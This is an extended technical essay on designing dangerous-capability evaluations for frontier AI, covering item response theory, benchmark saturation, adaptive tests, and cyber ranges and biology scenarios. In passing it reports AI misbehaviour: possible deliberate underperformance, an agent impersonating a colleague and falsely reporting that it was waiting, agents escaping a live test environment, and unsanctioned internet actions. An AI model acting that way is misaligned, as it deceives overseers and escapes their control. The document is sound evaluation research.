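*Item response theory* makes this precise. Education researchers developed it to measure traits that nobody can observe directly, and *On the Assessment of Benchmark Suites for Algorithm Comparison* (2021) credits much of it to work by Lord in 1952 and Rasch in 1960. The theory places test-takers and items on the same scale. In its two-parameter version, a model with ability θ passes an item with probability

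*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *b* is the item's difficulty and *a* is its *discrimination*, meaning how steeply the chance of passing rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance.

The *information* from an item is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the estimated ability is 1 divided by the square root of the total. For items with *a* = 2, the effect of a mismatch is large:

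| Ability minus difficulty | Chance of passing | Information per item | Items needed to equal 60 matched ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 60 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.42 | 143 |
| 2 | 98% | 0.071 | 849 |
| 3 | 99.8% | 0.0099 | 6,081 |

Items that are too hard by the same amount give the same information as items that are too easy.

An item with lower discrimination can give more information when its difficulty is far from the model's ability. With *a* = 1, an item matched to the model's ability gives 0.25 units of information, a quarter as much as the sharper item. Three units away, it gives 0.045, more than four times as much as the sharper item gives at that distance. A designer who doesn't know how capable the next model will be should therefore include some less discriminating items.

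Multiple-choice questions have a further weakness, because a model that knows none of the answers will still get about a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) recommends item response theory for AI benchmarks and describes versions of it that account for guessing. In the standard version, a 25% chance of guessing correctly cuts the information from an item by 40% when the item's difficulty matches the model's ability.

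The theory also assumes that a single ability drives the results and that results on different items are independent at any given level of that ability. Both assumptions are doubtful for AI models. Evaluators have to estimate each item's difficulty from the results of existing models, which are few and often closely related. If no model has passed an item, evaluators can tell only that it is either too hard for the best model or broken.

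### Placing items around a threshold

Suppose the designer has 60 items with *a* = 2 and can choose their difficulty. The table gives the standard error of the ability estimate for three layouts, depending on how far the model is from the threshold in either direction:

| Layout | At the threshold | 1 unit away | 2 units away | 3 units away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 60 at the threshold | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.49 | 1.30 |
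| 20 each at −1, 0 and 1 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.78 |
| 12 each at −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.41 |

The first layout is best if evaluators only need to know whether a model has crossed this threshold. It measures models far from the threshold imprecisely, but there is rarely doubt about which side they are on. The widest layout is better for seeing how fast models are approaching the threshold, or how far past it they are. Most evaluators want some of both kinds of information, and a company with two thresholds, such as OpenAI's "High" and "Critical", needs items near each.

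A saturated test can still be informative. When a model passes every item at a threshold's level of difficulty, evaluators have good evidence that it has crossed that threshold, and they need harder items only to test for the next one. But someone has to judge where each threshold lies on the scale, because statistics can't determine how much ability is dangerous.

Saturation is a bigger problem when a developer wants to show that a model is still safe. To show this, evaluators need items that match the danger threshold in difficulty and that the model fails. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* argues that fixed benchmarks for this purpose are running out. Without such items, a developer can report at most that it can't rule out the danger.

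Differences in difficulty can also distort the balance set by the content outline. Suppose the outline divides an area's items equally between two cells, with 30 items on acquisition, all at the threshold, and 30 on delivery, all two units easier. For a model near the threshold, the acquisition items provide 30 units of information and the delivery items about 2, so acquisition accounts for 93% of the information about that model. The designer should therefore plan a range of difficulties within every cell, not just within the area as a whole.

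### Biology tests after several generations of models

In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, published by the research organisation RAND in August, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied benchmarks covering biology that can be used for good or harm. They combined item response theory with a taxonomy for interpreting the tasks, to find out what benchmark data can reveal about AI's new capabilities. Many tasks were no longer informative, but a frontier of tasks still distinguished between models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are theorized to be relevant to real-world risks.

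Part of that last finding is almost inevitable, because once models pass the easy tasks, further gains can appear only in the hard ones. The more worrying part is that the hard tasks are also the ones thought to matter for an attack, although this is only a theory. Item response theory can show that a task separates strong models from weak ones, but not that success on it would help anyone build a weapon.

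Other evidence points to rapid saturation. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, a review of eight companies, found that the public benchmarks in recent model reports had all saturated rapidly, including some designed to capture practical laboratory skills. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* evaluated 27 models on eight benchmarks and found that the top score on the text questions of the Virology Capabilities Test had more than quadrupled in about three years.

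A virology test with 322 questions about troubleshooting experiments is still hard enough to measure improvement in the best models. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, while the latest models scored between 55% and 61%. Whether measuring further improvement is useful depends on the threshold. Models have already crossed it if it is set at an expert's skill at answering such questions. Harder written questions may not help much if the threshold is the ability to get a novice through the actual laboratory work.

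A test can also produce a middling average when the difficulty of its questions is badly chosen. In October 2026, Scale AI and an American government centre released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that about 30 models were generally 50% accurate, with the best at roughly 67%. The 17-point gap means at least about 100 questions separate the best models from the typical one. The averages don't show whether the other 500 also separate them, or whether both pass the same 300 or so and fail the rest.

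If evaluators count refusals as failures, easy items will look hard and capable models will look weak. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes newer models that score below older ones in the same family because their developers added safeguards. Evaluators should record refusals separately and, where they can, test a version of the model without the safeguards.

When allocating items, designers should count only the informative ones. If 45 of an area's minimum of 60 items are saturated well below the threshold, only 15 can affect the verdict. New items should go first to cells where no item near the threshold still separates models. But every cell should keep a few easy items, because an attacker needs the easy steps too, and a model that fails easy items while passing hard ones may be refusing or deliberately underperforming.

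### METR's shortage of long tasks

METR's time-horizon suite had many tasks, but very few at the highest levels of difficulty. METR ranks its tasks, most of them in software, by how long they take a skilled person. For each model, it then fits a curve relating task length to the chance of success. The model's *time horizon* is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. Because METR measures difficulty by human working time, it can rank a task before any model has passed it.

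According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. This helped only until February 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was 12 hours. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. To bound a model's ability from above and below, a test needs both tasks that the model fails and tasks that it passes, and Opus 4.6 had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite.

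The next estimate was even less precise. An early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an estimated horizon of "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, citing the news site The Decoder, reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer. That leaves 26 tasks between 8 and 16 hours and 197 below 8. METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with this suite, and the small number of tasks that long supports its judgment. Even if a model passed all five, the 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate on such tasks would start at 48%, so those five alone couldn't establish that it passes half of such tasks.

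With so few long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction to the statistical model that lowered the estimated time horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% but affected earlier ones less.

METR has since extended the suite. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update on capabilities relevant to automating AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, the new tasks include some that would take people far longer than the original ones and some that are more open-ended. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the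 designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

These tasks give METR items that models still fail, but models may fail them for a different reason than they fail long tasks. A 40-hour programming task may be hard because it is long, and a short philosophical one because it requires judgement. If both go on one scale, a model that improves only at programming could appear to have stopped improving once it can solve all the programming tasks. It would be safer to treat judgement as a separate cell with its own range of difficulties.

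Designers who wait for saturation before starting to write long tasks will probably be too late. Newsroom America gives a doubling time of about four months for the horizon in the original plot. At that rate, models will catch up in about eight months with a suite whose hardest tasks are four times as long as the best model's current horizon.

### Choosing the next item from earlier answers

An *adaptive test* avoids wasting items that are too easy or too hard for the model. It starts with an item of medium difficulty, re-estimates the model's ability after each answer, and picks the remaining item that gives the most information at that estimate. A model that keeps passing soon gets only hard items.

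*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* analysed 192 models' answers to more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks and found that 1–3% of the questions, or roughly 50 to 150, were enough to predict performance. *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?* (2025) also proposes an adaptive test for estimating a model's ability, though the method needs additional assumptions. For short questions with automatic scoring, evaluators may as well run the whole set. Adaptive testing is more attractive when each item takes hours or an expert has to grade the answer.

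An adaptive test can predict a model's score on the full item set without covering every threat area, because it selects items by how much information they give about ability, regardless of the content outline. If most of the hard items are about production, a strong model will get a test that is mostly about production, and a weaker model will get a different mix. The two ability estimates may be on the same scale, but evaluators will have hardly tested the strong model on acquisition or delivery.

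Quotas for each cell keep an adaptive test close to its planned mix of threat areas. Suppose the outline for a 40-item test assigns 12 items (30%) to acquisition, 20 (50%) to production and 8 (20%) to delivery. After ten items, the test should have used 3, 5 and 2. If it has used 1, 8 and 1, acquisition is two items short and delivery is one short, so the procedure next picks the most informative acquisition item.

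The quotas usually reduce precision only slightly. Suppose the best acquisition items are one unit away from the model's ability and give 0.42 units of information each, while the other cells have matched items that give 1. The 40 items then provide about 33 units of information instead of 40. This makes the standard error 10% larger, which is acceptable for a result that covers the outline. If a cell's best items are three units away, the quota still ensures that the model attempts them, but the results add almost no information. The designer then has to write items for that cell that better match the model's ability.

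An adaptive test also relies on difficulty estimates from earlier models. If a developer trains a new model intensively on laboratory protocols, items that used to be hard may become easy for that model alone, and the test will choose items poorly matched to the model's ability. Adaptive tests also reuse the same few informative items, which makes those items more likely to leak.

### Replacing leaked and saturated items

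A leaked item is one whose answer may have entered a model's training data. The model can then answer from memory, so the item no longer measures the skill. Max Fenkell of Scale AI told FedScoop that models overfit to widely distributed tests, which is why the company held back DualChem's data. To check for a leak, evaluators can write new items of about the same difficulty in the same cell. If a model passes 90% of the old items but only 60% of the new ones, the old ones may have leaked.

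Replacing saturated items can disturb the outline even more than adaptive testing does, because the change is permanent. Suppose an area has six cells of ten items each, three of them about textbook knowledge and one about troubleshooting. Eight items saturate in each textbook cell and two in each of the other three, for a total of 30. If the writers find it easiest to produce hard new items about troubleshooting and put all 30 there, they will change the balance of the test without having decided to. Troubleshooting will have 38 of the 60 items, or 63%, and each textbook cell will have only two.

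The remedy is again a quota that puts each replacement in the cell that lost an item. A replacement for a leaked item should be about as difficult as the original, while a replacement for a saturated item should usually be harder. When a cell has no harder items because the step is easy, the designer should keep a few of the old items and record that models have mastered the step. Filling the space with items from another cell would hide this finding.

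New items also make scores from different years hard to compare. If last year's model passed 70% of the old set and this year's passes 55% of a harder new set, either model could be the more capable one. Evaluators should run last year's model on the new items as well. If it passes only 35% of them, the new model has improved. Evaluators should also include some of the same unleaked items in both sets, because the old model may no longer be available and shared items let them place the other items on the same scale.

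Some items need replacing because they were flawed from the start. *Fantastic Bugs* (2025) uses statistical signals to flag items for revision. The simplest signal is the correlation between passing an item and doing well on the rest of the test. If weak models pass an item more often than strong ones, evaluators should check the answer key. They should remove the item only if they find and document a fault, because it could instead be measuring a skill that the other items miss.

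### Results that outsiders can check

An area's average score doesn't show any of these problems. Outsiders can't tell from a published score of 67% whether the informative items are all in one cell, whether the hardest items are broken, or whether the evaluators have replaced a third of the set since testing the last model.

*AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should by default publish each item's content, the test conditions, and every model's responses and scores. To show that this is feasible, the paper presents OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. It also analyzes 1,000 items from MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge test designed to be harder than its predecessor. Many of the items were already very easy for 72 models released after June 2024, and some separated strong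 models from weak ones poorly even though experts had reviewed them.

The team also grouped a set of simple deduction puzzles, about which animals are afraid of which, by which models passed them. The groups largely matched the correct answers. In one group, the answer to all 240 puzzles was "sheep". So part of the difference between models was apparently a preference for naming certain animals rather than skill at deduction, which an average score would not show.

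Item results can also show that a benchmark combines different abilities. The research institute Ai2 built a tool, BenchMIRT, to detect this and applied it to WildJailbreak, which mixes harmful prompts with harmless ones that a model should answer. The harmful prompts were more closely associated with safety, and the harmless ones with general reasoning.

METR already publishes its raw data and analysis code, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, so other researchers can refit the curves under their own assumptions. Publishing biological and chemical items in full would be reckless. The case for OpenEval allows for restricted access, held-out items and delayed release, mainly to limit leaks. It also addresses the objection about extra work, on the grounds that evaluators have already generated the responses and most of the remaining effort is conversion and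 quality control.

Without publishing any hazardous text, a developer could release a table listing each item's number, cell, estimated difficulty and date added, and whether each model passed, failed or refused it. Outsiders could then count the informative items in each cell and recalculate the score with different weights. They couldn't check whether an item belongs in its cell or whether its answer is right, so a few vetted reviewers would still have to read the items. The table could still show attackers which steps a model is good at, so for the most sensitive areas the public version may need broader cells than the reviewers' version.

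## Scenario tests and dynamic tests

Even an item set with informative items in every cell usually tests the steps of an attack one at a time, whereas an attacker has to carry them out in order, and each step depends on how the earlier ones went. A *scenario test* links several steps of a realistic course of events into one task. A *dynamic test* puts the model in an environment that responds to its actions, for instance by returning an error message or locking an account after three wrong passwords. Many tests are both, but writing a complete attack plan in a single answer is only a scenario test, and debugging one short program is only a dynamic test.

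### What short questions miss

A short question usually supplies everything the model needs and ends once the model answers, so it doesn't test whether the model can decide what to do next, notice that an earlier answer was wrong, or change its plan when conditions change. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a set of end-to-end hacking scenarios, is meant to test these abilities. Irregular reports that models commonly write code or analyse a network well, but fail when they have to put such tasks in sequence, follow a branching operation, or fix their own errors.

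Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk, which seems backwards. If a model can do each step but fails the whole task, testing only the steps makes it look more dangerous than it is. Short items do underestimate a model, however, when it makes mistakes that it could have noticed and corrected during a longer task.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. A short test item about how to send a message would probably not have revealed this problem.

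Wang and colleagues used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence that the agents had made an error before the run failed, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. These figures don't show how often agents recover from errors, because the sample contains only failures, and runs in which an agent noticed and fixed its mistake would mostly have succeeded.

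### Three methods and what they cost

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three methods that developers use to decide whether a model has a dangerous capability:

| Method | What evaluators do | What a reassuring result shows | Time and resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative capability assessment | Compare the model's benchmark scores with those of an earlier model | The model is weaker than one that was safe without safeguards, or similar to one whose safeguards it will share | Days |
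| Bottleneck assessment | Test skills that experts consider barriers to severe harm | At least one barrier remains | A few days to a couple of weeks |
| Threat simulation | Run a substantial part of an attack from end to end, often comparing people with and without the model | The model adds little to the chance of success in a realistic setting | "Extremely resource intensive" |

Comparison with known models works best for models well behind the frontier. A model more capable than any before it has no stronger model to be compared with, and near a threshold even a small gain in benchmark scores may matter.

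A bottleneck assessment is reassuring only if the experts chose the right barrier. A model that can't think up a new biological weapon may still help someone produce an existing one. Attackers may also combine two models with complementary abilities.

Threat simulation doesn't depend on identifying the barriers, but it isn't fully realistic. Evaluators have to use harmless substitutes for dangerous steps, and they give participants a clear goal, a laboratory and materials that real attackers would have to obtain. Human studies also need many participants. In the bicycle example, where the model raised beginners' success rate from 30% to 45%, a study needs about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The Forum suggests that developers may do better to run such studies periodically, to assess the general risk from current models, than to repeat them for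 every release.

The methods need different item sets. A comparison needs many low-effort items spread over the outline, while a bottleneck assessment concentrates items in the few cells where attackers get stuck. A threat simulation follows one path through the outline and leaves the others untested. The Forum describes a rough order of comparison, bottleneck assessment, then simulation, with evaluators moving on when the less demanding method can't rule out the danger. In practice, developers may run several at once.

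### Ten steps at 90%

If an attack has ten necessary steps, a model passes each one 90% of the time, and the results are independent, it completes the whole attack 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to find the longest chain that a model can complete at a given success rate. With a success rate of *p* per step, the chance of completing the chain falls to *s* after about

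ln *s* / ln *p*

steps. At 90% per step, the chance of finishing drops below one half at the seventh step.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 32 steps | Steps until success falls below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 0.1% | 4 |
| 90% | 35% | 3% | 7 |
| 95% | 60% | 19% | 14 |
| 99% | 90% | 72% | 69 |

Raising the success rate per step from 95% to 99% nearly quadruples the chance of completing 32 steps. On a set of short items, the same improvement looks minor, and evaluators might call the set saturated.

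For the same reason, short items predict long chains poorly. Suppose a model passes 57 of 60 items, or 95%. The 95% confidence interval for its true pass rate runs from about 86% to 99%, so its predicted success over 32 steps could be anywhere from less than 1% to about 72%. Even this range assumes that the short items are as hard as the steps in the attack and that the steps are independent.

### Why the steps aren't independent

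A model's mistakes can make its later mistakes more likely. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, told them which words to look up, and asked them to keep a running total. Five of the seven models almost always got the first step right, but even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. The researchers then replaced the models' earlier answers with answers containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models didn't fix this, but models that reason before answering largely avoided it.

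Recovering from errors raises the completion rate. Suppose a model in the ten-step attack can retry each failed step once, with the same 90% chance of success. It then passes each step 99% of the time and completes the attack 90% of the time instead of 35%. This requires the model to notice its failures and the environment to allow another try.

Steps may also share a source of difficulty. Suppose a model passes every step on half of its targets and 80% of the steps on the other half. It averages 90% per step and completes the ten-step attack on about 55% of targets (half of 100% plus half of 11%). Because the failures are concentrated on the hard targets, the model completes more attacks than it would if the same failures were spread evenly across all targets.

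The evidence on real tasks is mixed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) argues that success falls faster than the independent-steps formula predicts. Qwen3 30B passed 75.8% of short tasks, so the formula predicts 33.0% on tasks about four times as long, but the model passed only 22.2%. However, the study's ten models averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on long ones, while the formula predicts only 34% from the short-task average (76.3% to the fourth power). Applying the formula to each model separately and averaging the results would give a somewhat higher prediction, but probably still below 50.5%. So most of the models seem to have done better than the formula predicts.

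METR's data don't settle the matter either. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) found that a constant risk of failure per minute of human working time fitted the data fairly well. If the risk is constant, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. Toby Ord, who wrote the paper, later concluded that the risk probably falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that a curve of success against task length can't establish this. If some tasks are easy for a model and others are hard, the long tasks it completes will mostly be easy ones. The risk then appears to fall with length, even if it is constant or rises within each task.

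Repeated runs of the same task contain more information. Zhao cites an analysis that found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs in METR's data were all passes or all failures, compared with about 60% expected if runs were independent. The agreement between runs gives Zhao some evidence against a falling risk, but in METR's newer data the result depends on how the human times were obtained. Evaluators therefore have to test a chain to know whether a model can complete it.

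### When a person does the missing step

Under the chain formula, a model that can't do one of the steps has zero chance of completing the attack alone. For example, a model that passes each of nine steps 95% of the time but always fails the tenth never completes the attack. If a person can do the tenth step, the two together succeed 0.95⁹ ≈ 63% of the time.

A step that the model can't complete may be easy for a person, such as making a phone call or moving a test tube. An expert attacker may also need the model for only one or two steps. So testing the model alone is a reasonable guide to threats in which it acts alone, but can greatly underestimate how much it would help a human attacker. It can also overestimate that help, because a novice may misunderstand correct instructions or fail to notice wrong ones. If the threat model involves a person, someone should play that part in at least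 some of the tests.

### Three steps of a biological pathway

*ABC-Bench* has three tasks corresponding to steps towards assembling a hazardous DNA sequence: designing DNA fragments, evading the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders, and programming a laboratory robot. Models work as agents with software tools and, for the robot task, a simulator. A program scores their work against fixed criteria and gives partial credit for each one met.

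The researchers tested eight models ten times on each task. For comparison, they recruited people with a biology doctorate or equivalent experience and at least two years of Python programming. These experts had up to five hours per task and spent 175 hours in total.

| Task | Experts' average score | Models' average scores | Models that refused at least half the samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fragment design | 0.33 (12 people) | 0.70 to 1.00 | 3 |
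| Screening evasion | 0.22 (13 people) | 0.39 to 0.78 | 4 |
| Liquid-handling robot | 0.20 (9 people) | 0.51 to 1.00 | 0 |

The paper reports that all the models outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. For screening evasion, this can apply only to models that answered, because the scores exclude refusals. Three of the eight models refused every sample on that task, and a fourth refused 90%. A model with no score there may be just as capable as the others.

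The experts may also have been at a disadvantage because every task required writing code, which isn't how most biologists would approach DNA design. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* suggests that screening evasion may be the most relevant comparison, because it depends more on biological creativity and the experts were most competitive there.

Partial-credit scores aren't probabilities, so multiplying them (0.94 × 0.78 × 1.00 = 0.73 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview) doesn't give a model's chance of completing all three steps. If a model meets four of a task's five criteria every time, it scores 0.8 and never completes the task. Each task also started afresh, so no model had to work with its own earlier output. *ABC-Bench* is a dynamic test of separate steps rather than a scenario test, and the three steps cover only a small part of the pathway.

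The laboratory check was closer to a scenario test. OpenAI's o4-mini-high wrote code for a real robot, while a human assistant gave the model photographs of the equipment, told it where the materials were, and passed on error messages. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly. The model had done worse in the simulator, possibly because it didn't always check its own work there, whereas in the laboratory the assistant kept returning errors until the code ran.

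A simulated test without an assistant would therefore have underestimated what this model and a helper could do together. However, three successes in three attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%. The experiment used a model from 2025 and a standard commercial kit, so it provides little evidence about how far current models could get with harder procedures.

### A simulated attack with 32 steps

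The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests cyber capabilities with narrow tasks and *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, The Last Ones, represents a company network with about 20 machines. The 32-step attack starts after the attacker has gained access to the network, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours.

AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model.

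Results improved within weeks. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* had earlier reported 2 of 10 for GPT-5.5. The newer Mythos version was also the first model to finish AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

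In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* added results for open-weight models, which anyone can download. The best of them, GLM-5.2, got about as far in The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released less than seven months earlier. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled.

The ranges gave AISI information that its narrow tasks no longer could. Mythos Preview passed the six longest narrow tasks every time. GPT-5.5 passed five of them every time, and the sixth every time once AISI removed the compute limit. Those tasks revealed no obvious weakness in either model, yet GPT-5.5 failed the 32-step attack in 7 of 10 attempts.

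Ten attempts are too few to show by themselves that the newer Mythos version is better, because the 95% confidence interval is 7% to 65% for 3 successes in 10 and 26% to 88% for 6 in 10. Its success on Cooling Tower, which the older version never finished, makes an improvement more likely. A 30% success rate may be enough for an attacker, since five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success, provided that a failed attempt doesn't alert the target.

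Mythos Preview probably passed many steps almost every time and got stuck on a few difficult ones, although seven failed attempts are too few to be sure. Its ten attempts averaged 22 steps, for a total of 220. The three complete attempts account for 96 of these, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. If every step had the same independent chance of success, a completion rate of 30% would imply a chance of about 96.3% per step, and failed attempts would end after an average of about 12 steps instead of 18.

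AISI's ranges were easier than well-defended networks because they had no active defenders and did not penalise models for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of cyber ranges, found that models left warning signs when they faced defences, and that their results varied a lot from run to run. If the threat model involves targets with active defenders, a dynamic test should include them.

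Giving models a live environment also creates risks. Agents escaped from one in the July 2026 Hugging Face incident, and AISI found unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of one of its challenges.

### Partial credit

If AISI had recorded only whether a model finished The Last Ones, every model before Mythos Preview would have scored zero. Counting steps showed that Opus 4.6 was already getting halfway. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends measuring gradual progress for this reason, for instance with milestones within a long task. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests that partial credit might give earlier warning of new capabilities.

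The way evaluators calculate partial credit determines which parts of the scenario matter most. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a benchmark for agents that collect and present information from the web, divides each task into checkpoints, and each checkpoint into smaller steps. Suppose a task has one checkpoint with two steps, both correct, and another with eight steps, four of them correct. The benchmark's four measures give very different scores:

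| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete success only | 0% |
| Share of checkpoints fully completed | 50% |
| Average share of each checkpoint completed | 75% |
| Share of all steps completed | 60% |

The last measure gives the second checkpoint four times the weight of the first, only because somebody divided it into more steps. The same thing happened to the query counts in the Biothreat framework. If a scenario's steps belong to different cells, designers should combine them using the weights in the content outline.

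Scenario tests also need to score each cell separately. *InteractiveWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that help people with physical tasks, gives each capability its own checks. An assistant can earn credit for capabilities it showed during a task it failed, and completing a task doesn't automatically earn it credit for every capability. In a cyber scenario, a model that happens to find an exposed password may finish the attack without showing that it can break in.

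A harder problem is how to score steps that the model never reached. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a scenario in which an outside criminal group attacks a facility, with these invented results:

| Cell | Attempts that reached it | Passed | Pass rate when reached | Pass rate over all ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Getting into the network | 10 | 8 | 80% | 80% |
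| Moving between systems | 8 | 6 | 75% | 60% |
| Avoiding detection | 6 | 2 | 33% | 20% |
| Causing damage | 2 | 2 | 100% | 20% |

The last column makes "causing damage" look as hard as "avoiding detection", although the model passed it both times it got that far. But two successes are weak evidence, since they are compatible with a true success rate as low as 16%. The attempts that got that far may also have been unusually easy. Evaluators should report how many attempts reached each cell and treat those that didn't as missing results, not failures.

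AISI ran into this problem with Cooling Tower, which is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment. In April, Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial part. AISI therefore warned that the result didn't necessarily show the model was bad at attacking such equipment.

Evaluators can fill these gaps by starting some attempts in the middle, with the environment set up as if the model had already completed the earlier steps. In the example, ten attempts that start just before the final stage would provide much more evidence about that cell than the two that reached it from the beginning. Such attempts also show what the model could do for an attacker who had completed the earlier steps without it. However, a model that starts in the middle doesn't have to deal with its own earlier mistakes, so evaluators should report these results separately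 from those of complete attempts.

### A mixed design

Scenarios are expensive, mainly because they take so much expert time. Experts have to design the scenario, build the environment, check that the attack is possible, and ideally try it out on other experts. This can easily take as long as writing hundreds of short questions. Computing adds to the expense. A run of a cyber range with Opus 4.6 cost AISI about $85, compared with about $15 for a narrow task that the model reliably solved. A multiple-choice question costs far less than either.

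Suppose a designer has 1,000 hours of expert time for the cyber area. A short item takes one hour and a scenario takes 200. The outline has the eight cells that contain items in the earlier table of insiders and outside criminals. The threat model includes six paths, which account for 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 6% and 4% of the expected harm. If the designer builds scenarios for the highest-weight paths first and divides the remaining time equally between the cells, the options are:

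| Scenarios | Expected harm on the paths they cover | Short items per cell | Margin per cell at a 50% score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 125 | ±9 |
| 1 | 40% | 100 | ±10 |
| 2 | 65% | 75 | ±11 |
| 3 | 80% | 50 | ±14 |
| 4 | 90% | 25 | ±20 |
| 5 | 96% | 0 | no estimate |

The first two scenarios widen the margin by only about two points and cover almost two thirds of the expected harm. The fourth covers another 10% but widens the margin from ±14 to ±20. Two or three scenarios would be sensible here. Evaluators who test five would have no evidence if a model were very good at a step that occurs only on the sixth path.

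The estimates of harm may be wrong by a large factor, so the designer shouldn't follow the ranking too strictly. If the two highest paths share four of their five steps, a scenario for the third path may reveal more than one for the second. The designer can also rotate the lower-weight paths so that each gets a scenario every few rounds, while the short items keep covering every cell.

Automatic generation may reduce the work needed to build each path. *RangeFactory* (2026) produced 1,148 working cyber ranges from 287 attack chains by placing each chain in four different network contexts. At that scale, evaluators could test far more paths than with AISI's two hand-built ranges. They can also compare a model's results across variants of one chain to see how it performs when conditions change but the attack stays the same. The four variants shouldn't count as independent scenarios, just as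 ten questions about one task don't count as ten independent items. Someone also has to check whether the generated chains resemble attacks that matter. No comparable generator exists yet for laboratory work.

Evaluators should not average the results of short items and scenarios together. If a test had 400 short items and three scenarios, and each scenario counted as one item, completing all three scenarios would add less than one percentage point to a model's score. A completed scenario can show that a model has crossed a threshold, if the scenario is realistic and the threshold describes that kind of attack. A failed scenario is weaker evidence of safety, because the model might succeed with more attempts, more computing power or a person's help. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still completing more steps as it approached the limit of 100 million *tokens*, the units of text that models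 process.

Short items can help explain a failure. When GLM-5.2 stalled, AISI couldn't tell whether the model lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to keep a long operation going. If a model stalls while moving between systems but passes 45 of the 50 short items in that cell, it probably has the skill but struggles to use it in sequence. Evaluators can check by starting the model just before that step. If it succeeds, the developer should assume that an attacker could get past the stall by restarting the model with a clean record. If the model passes only five of the short items, the step itself is probably the barrier, and the evaluators should find out whether the attackers in the threat model could do that step without help.

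## Finding concentration and gaps in an item set

A set of short items and scenarios can drift from even a careful outline as people add and replace items, so auditors compare the finished set with the plan. They look for *concentration*, where a few cells hold so many items that they dominate the result, and for *gaps*, including cells that have some items but too few to support a conclusion.

### Fixing the outline and labelling every item

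Auditors should settle the cells, the weights and the rule for including items before they count anything. Otherwise they can make almost any item set look balanced by redrawing the cells. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) recommends a similar order for audits inside a company. The auditors first trace how a harm could occur, then list every point where the company could catch it, before examining anything. For a catastrophic cyberattack, the list includes the cyber evaluation itself, monitoring after release, and the company's response to incidents.

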